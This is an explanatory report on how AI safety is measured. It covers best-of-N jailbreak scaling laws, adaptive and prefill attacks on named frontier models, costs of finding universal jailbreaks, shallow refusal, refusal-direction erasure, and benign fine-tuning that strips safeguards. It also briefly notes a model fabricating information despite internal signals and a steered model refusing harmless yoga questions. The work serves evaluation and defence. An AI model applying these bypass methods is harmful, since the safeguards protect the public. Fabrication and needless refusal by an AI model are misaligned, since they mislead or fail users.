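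A needless refusal can also do serious harm. A programmer who meets one may lose a minute, but someone who writes to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and is turned away may not ask anyone else. If that refusal were a tenth as bad as a harmful answer, the threshold for refusing would be 1/11, or about 9%, 90 times as high as in the first example. A model tuned to refuse at the slightest risk of helping someone make a biological weapon would then be far too quick to refuse people seeking mental health support.

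## What does a score on ordinary prompts say about a model under attack?

A determined user can reword a refused request and try again, which the rule for weighing refusals does not take into account. A harmless response rate is an average over a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If a model declines 999 of 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request, its average is 99.9%, but an attacker can still succeed by finding the remaining wording.

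The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. An AI system declined their request for a lethal mixture, but after they sent it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them step-by-step instructions. Per-prompt scoring would have counted the first response, and probably most of the later ones, in the model's favor.

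A poor score on ordinary prompts is strong evidence that a model is insecure, because an attacker can always send the plain request. A model that fails on 5% of plain requests will fail on at least 5% of them under attack. The failure rate under attack could be higher, so a good score doesn't show that a model is secure.

### One success in many attempts

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of drawing out harmful help. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

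chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model responds harmlessly to 99.9% of attack attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who automates 1,000 of them has a 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 95% after about 3,000.

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard and that attempts are independent. Both assumptions are wrong in practice, and the errors can be large.

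### Easy and hard requests

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent several models up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on one request (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain words, on 41% after 100 varied attempts per request, and on 78% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful help on none of the plain requests, but on 50% after 10,000 varied attempts per request.

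These models are now old, but the way the rate grew is still instructive. If every request had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have meant 99.5% after 1,000. Claude had reached only 78% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the results of many models well:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts per request, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Fitting this curve to Claude's two results gives about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000.

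Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slower growth using the same data. The formula holds for each request separately, but *p* varies widely between requests. The table compares two invented test sets, both with an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt. In the mixed set, a tenth of the requests have a 9.1% chance of success per attempt and the rest have a 0.1% chance.

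| Attempts per request | All requests equally hard | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 67% |

After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests in the mixed set, so any further gain has to come from the hard ones. Requests in a real set vary in difficulty across a range, not just two levels. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law when the number of requests with very small *p* itself follows a power law near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B was the exception. The attacker succeeded on every request within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average, which rose faster than a power law.

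A single-attempt score puts only loose limits on how often a model will fail under repeated attack. If 0.1% of single attempts succeed on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at each request could succeed at least once on anywhere from 0.1% to 63% of requests. The share is lowest if the same few requests always succeed and the others never do, and highest if all requests are equally hard. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios, compared with the 67% expected if all scenarios had been equally hard.

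### When attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if something changes between them. When Hughes and colleagues sent the same plain requests repeatedly with the models' randomness set to zero, 500 attempts succeeded little more often than one. With normal randomness, varying the request gave 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of repeating it unchanged. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends checking any published figure based on repeated attempts by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the attempts were different from one another. If 1,000 attempts produced only ten distinct responses, the result would be 0.01, and the test would be much weaker than the number of attempts suggests.

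When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time, so many of the original successes were partly luck. This unreliability is a serious obstacle for someone who needs fifty harmful answers, but it matters little if they need only one.

Repeated attempts also create more chances for a judge to make an error. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless responses, 63% of requests would have at least one false success after 1,000 attempts per request, even if the model never failed. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response by hand for this reason.

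Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and the formula then understates the risk.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testing every request 10,000 times is expensive, so researchers try to extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the values of *p* across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They make *n* attempts at each request, fit the curve to the results, and predict the rate for a larger number of attempts N:

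success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

The fitted number α is small when many requests are very hard. Predictions of the rate at 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of under two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

The formula also shows how the safer of two models can become the less safe one as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts against each of two models, and α is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The success rates are then 12.5% and 3.3% on a single attempt, and about 75% and 84% within 1,000 attempts. The second model looks almost four times as safe in an ordinary test but is less safe against a persistent attacker. The researchers observed a similar reversal between two attack methods on GPT-4.1 mini. The method that was less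 successful on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

The shape of the curve is still in dispute. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that some attacks turn the slow growth into exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and that the apparent change to exponential growth may come from the small size of the test sets. A set of 159 requests contains few of the very hard ones that determine success rates at the largest budgets. Predictions have been reliable so far at ten times beyond the data, but at a thousand times they rest mostly on an assumption about requests that nobody has measured.

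### Forecasting rare failures at release

Even without a determined attacker, a popular product receives a very large number of harmful requests. A model that fails on 0.1% of a million such requests will give about 1,000 harmful answers, however the failures are spread across requests. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer wants to know whether the model will give even one harmful answer.

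Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. They replaced the yes-or-no result for each query with its elicitation probability, the probability that a response to that query shows the unwanted behavior. If each of *n* queries gets one response, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

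This is the earlier formula with a separate *p* for each query. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers take the ten riskiest queries in the test, fit a line relating each one's risk to its rarity, and extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test. The relation is another power law, this time between −log(p) and the number of queries.

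In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds.

| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly record a harmless response rate of 100%. Yet if the model received 100,000 such queries after release, one of them could be expected to produce a harmful response 10% of the time. Nobody could measure a probability of one in a hundred million by sampling, so for most experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to one particular harmful answer.

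The forecasting method was tested on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated this risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. That is accurate enough to show that a perfect test score will not last, but not to estimate the risk reliably.

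The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of query as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests.

### Old jailbreaks and new attackers

Developers have begun to include repeated and adaptive attacks in their published tests. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports two jailbreak tests, both run without production safeguards. The first uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models.

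Like the Production Benchmarks, a fixed set of old jailbreaks can make a new model look safer than it is, because the prompts target the weaknesses of older models. The developer may also have trained the new model to resist the attacker that wrote them, so a high score could mean only that the model has learned to recognize that attacker's style. To check for this, OpenAI had half the prompts written by a second attacker that it had not used to generate training data. A model that had learned only the first attacker's style would do much worse on that half. But the second attacker also aimed its prompts at older models, so the set still favors a new one.

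The same caution may apply to the figures in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it would remain against prompts written to defeat Astra.

The second test in the system card is closer to what an attacker does. The attackers talk with the model and change their approach in response to its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all of them. If it had a 98% chance of withstanding each attempt, independently of the others, its ordinary score would be 98%, but its score for a budget of 50 attempts would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in training, which is better evidence of a general improvement than the fixed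 set provides.

Astra's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, also depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 curated attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra, with safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's test, 15 independent attempts would give a chance of only about 3%, so Gray Swan's higher figure probably reflects harder attacks as well as more attempts. Both tests found a substantial improvement, but OpenAI's result alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

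Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and the attacker obtained useful information on 2 of 200 queries. That is a strong result, though with so few queries the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The result is also for the model and its safeguards together, so it can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's harmless response rates, which Anthropic measured with the production classifiers off.

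### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the response as harmful.

| Attack success rate | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
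|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One reworded attempt, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A developer who tested Opus 4.8 only with the fixed attacks could report that it withstood 99.8% of them. The adaptive search had a success rate 50 times as high. Part of that difference is because the six fixed attacks on each request counted as separate attempts, while a whole series of revisions in the adaptive search counted as one. But even if all 80 successful fixed attacks were on different requests, they would have succeeded on only 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for the adaptive search.

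Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust. Across the two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a different, possibly stronger attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the direction of the change from Fable 5 is more certain than its size. Fable 5.1 was more robust than Fable 5 on child safety, where the adaptive search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

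In this case, an ordinary score would have been a useful warning. On Anthropic's plain harmful requests through the API, Fable 5 failed 3.06% of the time and Fable 5.1 failed 5.33%, and the two models ranked in the same order under attack. One pair of models cannot establish a general rule, but this is some evidence that ordinary scores are relevant to security.

Franco also separates resisting an attack from not replying. Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded at similar rates: 10.1% against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to adaptive search came from refusing more often.

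That helps us understand the model, but the protection is still real, because an attacker who gets an empty reply has gained nothing. The drawback would be for people with legitimate requests, and this test included none. The result was different for the single reworded attempt. Among attempts that got a reply, its success rate still ranged from 0.7% for Fable 5 to 9.5% for Fable 5.1, so empty replies alone don't explain the difference.

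### How much work it takes to break a model

Testers can usually break a model eventually, so some measure how much effort it takes. They often look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole category of harmful requests. The best-known evidence of progress comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, breaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another released six months earlier. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

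Results from 2026 are in the same range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

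These hours measure the work of skilled specialists, but most people who want to misuse a model are not specialists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI built an automated toolkit from known attacks and used several hundred thousand prompts to test four models on dangers including chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

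| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, although specialists had broken pre-release versions of it within hours. The results are compatible because OpenAI had fixed the attacks that the specialists reported, and FAR.AI tested a limited set of known methods. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and found that for some models an expert attacker could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the toolkit did.

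Robustness has risen a lot, but mostly at certain companies and in certain subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's findings, reports that the same model took about five hours to break on a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harms. The talk attributes the improvement to companies' targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers, and not to models becoming more capable. Developers can therefore raise robustness in the subjects they choose to invest in, so a good result in biology is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks involving fraud or harassment.

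OpenAI argues that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single harmful answer matters less than whether the attacker can keep getting them. Suppose a project needs ten different answers, and the attacker has a 63% chance of getting each one within 1,000 attempts. If those chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only about 1% of the time, and may make thousands of attempts that an account monitor could notice. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the same method works on nearly every step. The effort needed to find one is therefore a better measure of the risk of serious misuse than the chance of one harmful answer.

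Attackers can also choose which model to use. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for what they want, the $14,000 it might cost to break Fable 5 does not protect anyone from them.

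## How deep does trained refusal go?

Two models can refuse the same share of harmful requests and still differ greatly in how easily they can be made to comply. One reason is that a refusal may depend on only its first few words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A response that starts with "I cannot" will therefore most likely continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure, here is" will most likely continue as an answer.

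In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and deep if the model can recover after a harmful start. They tested two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

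The researchers then tested the base versions, which had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore achieve a nearly perfect score just by teaching a model a few opening words.

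### Where safety training changes the model

To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answer, one token at a time, and compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence at position k = sum over all tokens of P_chat × log(P_chat / P_base)

Here P_chat and P_base are the probabilities that the two versions assign to a token, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. If the base model starts its response with "Sure" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, and safety training changes these rates to 1% and 99%, the divergence at the first position is 0.99 × log(9.9) + 0.01 × log(0.011), or about 2.2. If the two versions make identical predictions at the twentieth token, the divergence there is zero.

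In both model families, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the two models' predictions were similar.

Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example responses hardly ever write one that starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model itself produces, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training rarely includes a harmful opening and can't correct what comes after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. When the earlier tokens almost determine the later ones, predictions of the later tokens respond only weakly to changes in the weights, so most of the training signal goes to the tokens that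 start the refusal.

The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of a harmful opening multiplied by the chance that the model continues it. Two models can therefore have equal scores even if their refusals differ in depth. The figures below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful opening | 1% | 9% |
| Chance of continuing after one | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful answers on ordinary prompts | 0.9% | 0.9% |
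| Harmful answers if something forces a harmful opening | 90% | 10% |

Both models have a harmless response rate of 99.1%, but Model A's harmlessness depends almost entirely on how its response begins. The chat version of Llama 2 was closer to Model A. When researchers made its response begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful help 42.1% of the time.

### Training a model to recover

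Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the training with what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They trained the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its behavior on those.

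| Test | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated attack on the prompt, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated attack on the prompt, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

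The divergence at later tokens also rose, as the researchers had intended. In a general test of helpfulness, the share of answers that beat a reference model's fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The first two rows are the least surprising, because the model was trained on this kind of opening. The other rows are better evidence that depth matters, since the recovery examples contained neither the automated attack nor the sampling changes. But the automated attack still worked almost one time in five.

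Later methods produce deeper changes too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely a model is to write each token of an unsafe response after safety training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average difference in log probability was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with training in stages. If the logarithms are natural, training in stages made a typical unsafe token about 8,100 times less likely, compared with about 27 times for the baseline. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts.

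A high divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions, and a change of style would also raise it, so the results under attack are more important. A model also may not need a high divergence everywhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the intervention early but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request that ends in a decision. The divergence then spreads over the assessment and fades after the decision.

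### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

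The direction did not fully control refusal in every model. With it erased, Llama 2 7B carried out 79.9% of HarmBench's harmful behaviors without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. Something other than this direction must have produced the remaining safe responses. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal, reporting several independent directions, and whole multi-dimensional regions of them, that do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconciled the two accounts. They found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect on how much it refused and over-refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how the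 model refused. A model can therefore represent refusal internally in several ways while a single adjustment still controls how much it refuses, which is a weakness if someone can use that adjustment to reduce refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a refusal direction is mostly distinct from a model's representation of harm. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer a harmful one, while at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

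The researchers then followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push made the model refuse such requests. So a model can refuse something it still classifies as harmless. It can also comply with something it classifies as harmful, since some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

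A refusal rate combines two steps, representing a request as harmful and refusing because of it. When a model answers a harmful request, either step may have failed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish these failures, which need different remedies. If the model failed to represent the harm, the developer needs more or better safety data. If it represented the harm but didn't refuse, the data may be adequate, and the developer needs to repair the link between harmfulness and refusal.

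It is less clear that the harmfulness signal is useful as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it that identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to jailbreak the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But these prompts had already got past the model's own refusals, so the test could not fairly compare the detector with refusal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treated refusal as a detector too, compared it with internal monitors on 15 models at the same false alarm rate, and found that the monitors did no better.

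### Low-resource languages

The gap between the two steps can be wide in languages with little text online. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

| Language group | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
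|---|---|---|
| High-resource | English, French, Chinese | 87.9% |
| Medium-resource | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | Swahili, Burmese, Yoruba | 43.9% |

A model that failed to understand Yoruba might produce such a result. To test this, the researchers took a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the models' activations still contained information about harm. This included several cases where the model refused few harmful requests.

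Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, however, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. If refusal depends on a suspicion score passing a threshold, the threshold had not adjusted to the lower scores. Aziz and colleagues corrected for this using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. They strengthened the harmfulness direction for requests that a small classifier flagged and removed it for the rest. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests (Youden's J, in percentage points) rose from about 34 to 54.5.

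The title slightly overstates the finding, because separation was weaker in some languages and the model still did not refuse some requests after the researchers strengthened the signal. The automated judge also labelled too many responses as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be lower.

Anthropic's harmful request test for Claude covers seven languages, none of which is low-resource by this study's grouping, so the overall score does not measure how Claude responds in low-resource languages, where these small models did worst.

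### When reasoning ends without a refusal

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which should give them more opportunity to detect harm. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied several open models, using a simple classifier, called a probe, trained to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. They applied the probe at every token to track how its prediction changed during the thinking.

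In models that did badly on safety tests, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or none of this drop, which the researchers call a refusal cliff. They traced it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of them brought attack success rates below 10%.

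Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that something later suppresses. But their probe may partly detect harmful subjects, because its examples of refusal were responses to harmful requests, while its examples of ordinary answers came from general conversations. In that case, the plateau would show that the model represented the harm, and the cliff would be the point where that representation failed to produce a refusal. Either way, the cause lies near the end of the reasoning, and a small amount of training can address it. Training on only the 1.7% of the safety data with the largest cliffs gave improvements comparable to training on all of it.

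### Further training on harmless data

Companies often train an existing model further, for example on their own documents. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this could weaken a model's refusals even when the new data was harmless. Their 2024 paper measured the effect on Llama 2 and Gemma, which started with harmful response rates of 1.5% and 1.8%. The table shows the rates after further training.

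| Harmless training data | Llama 2, ordinary training | Llama 2, protected opening | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Shallow alignment could explain this. If safety depends on the opening tokens, further training can undo it by changing only those, and a dataset of helpful answers contains many openings that are not refusals. The researchers tested this by penalizing changes to the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens than for the rest. As the "protected opening" columns show, this preserved most of Llama's safety. The model usually still learned almost as much, although its mathematics accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

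Gemma's harmful response rate hardly changed with ordinary training, so the risk from such training depends on the model as well as the data. After the same training in summarizing dialogues, one model's rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while another's rose from 1.8% to 2.0%. Anyone who adapts a model therefore has to test it again.

More recent small models have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on the same mathematics problems substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. Its proposed method preserves the internal structure behind refusal during training, and it kept much more of the models' safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that turns a safety signal into a refusal at the output, and that this explains both why models lose refusal easily and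 why developers can restore it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that even training designed to reverse a model's refusals left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

### Measuring refusal from the inside

*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster way to test adapted versions of a model. Its Refusal Alignment Score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a model's activations on harmful prompts match the refusal directions of an official, safety-trained version. The tester needs the model's weights but doesn't have to generate or judge any responses. On 18 versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests the model did not comply with, and it ranked 83% of pairs of models in the same order as that share. Scoring five models was between 3 and 80 times as fast as testing their responses.

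RAS is useful for finding versions that need closer testing, but it doesn't measure safety independently of refusal rates, because the researchers calibrate its scale with attack success rates from other models. The score is also relative to the official version of each model, which always gets about 97.7 out of 100, however it behaves. The official Gemma model would get this score even though it complied with 23.0% of the harmful requests. One adapted Gemma model matched the refusal directions less closely but complied with only 7.6%. Huang and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability of safety.

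RAS also does not directly measure depth, because it uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A model that refuses reliably at the first token but can't recover from a harmful opening could score as well as one that can.

### Spreading refusal through the network

Refusal also seems to be concentrated in certain parts of a model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied groups of weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, produced 17 to 27 refusals per set of 30 harmful prompts, while copying the attention weights produced 2 to 10. Copying the feed-forward weights also caused 11 refusals on 30 harmless prompts, while copying the attention weights caused none. Appropriate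 and needless refusal in that pair therefore depended largely on the same group of weights. In the other pair, the copied weights caused no needless refusals, but the test had only five harmless prompts.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make refusal less dependent on a few components. Their method, ABS-Align, identifies the neurons that matter most for safety. It then gradually switches them off during further training while rewarding the model for preferring safe responses, so the rest of the network has to take over. Switching the neurons off all at once would damage the model's other abilities and make safe behavior harder to restore.

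In four open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, disabling three times as many neurons as before had little effect on refusal. The models also became more resistant to erasing the refusal direction and to a range of jailbreak prompts, though the training had included neither. This is good evidence that the weakness came partly from how concentrated refusal was. The largest reduction in attack success, about 90%, applies only to some attacks. The researchers also excluded deliberate training on harmful data, which anyone with the weights can still do. Qi and colleagues found that such training still broke their recovery-trained model.

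### How much of this applies to frontier models?

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from open models, and most of them are small. RAS covers models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude or GPT models because they don't have access to the activations or to a version without safety training.

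Frontier models may also work differently. Most now reason before they answer, so they make much of the decision before the reply begins. An opening refusal also does not always determine the rest of the reply, as Claude Fable 5.1's answers about illegal drugs showed.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had a higher harmless response rate than the earlier Mythos Preview on ordinary harmful requests through the API, 97.09% against 95.86%. But Anthropic also found Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks, in which the tester adds harmful text to the conversation as if the model had written it.

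That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't test for shallow alignment, because the card's prefill score comes from inserting complete earlier replies. Qi and colleagues instead supplied the start of an unfinished reply. Anthropic describes that method as more powerful and has not made it generally available to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6. This restriction protects Claude but doesn't necessarily make its refusals any deeper. The developer of an open-weight model can't impose it, because whoever runs the model can choose how its replies begin.

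The card also describes failures that resemble the gap between harmfulness and refusal. When a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, Mythos 5 recognized that the information could help an abuser. It added warnings and caveats, but its answer was more specific than Mythos Preview's. A transcript like this can't show which internal signal failed. Anthropic's analysis of activations is more informative. It found that Mythos 5 sometimes fabricated information while its activations indicated that doing so was undesirable. So in at least one frontier model, an internal signal that something is wrong does not reliably stop the model from doing it.

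## Can scoring one request at a time detect split misuse?

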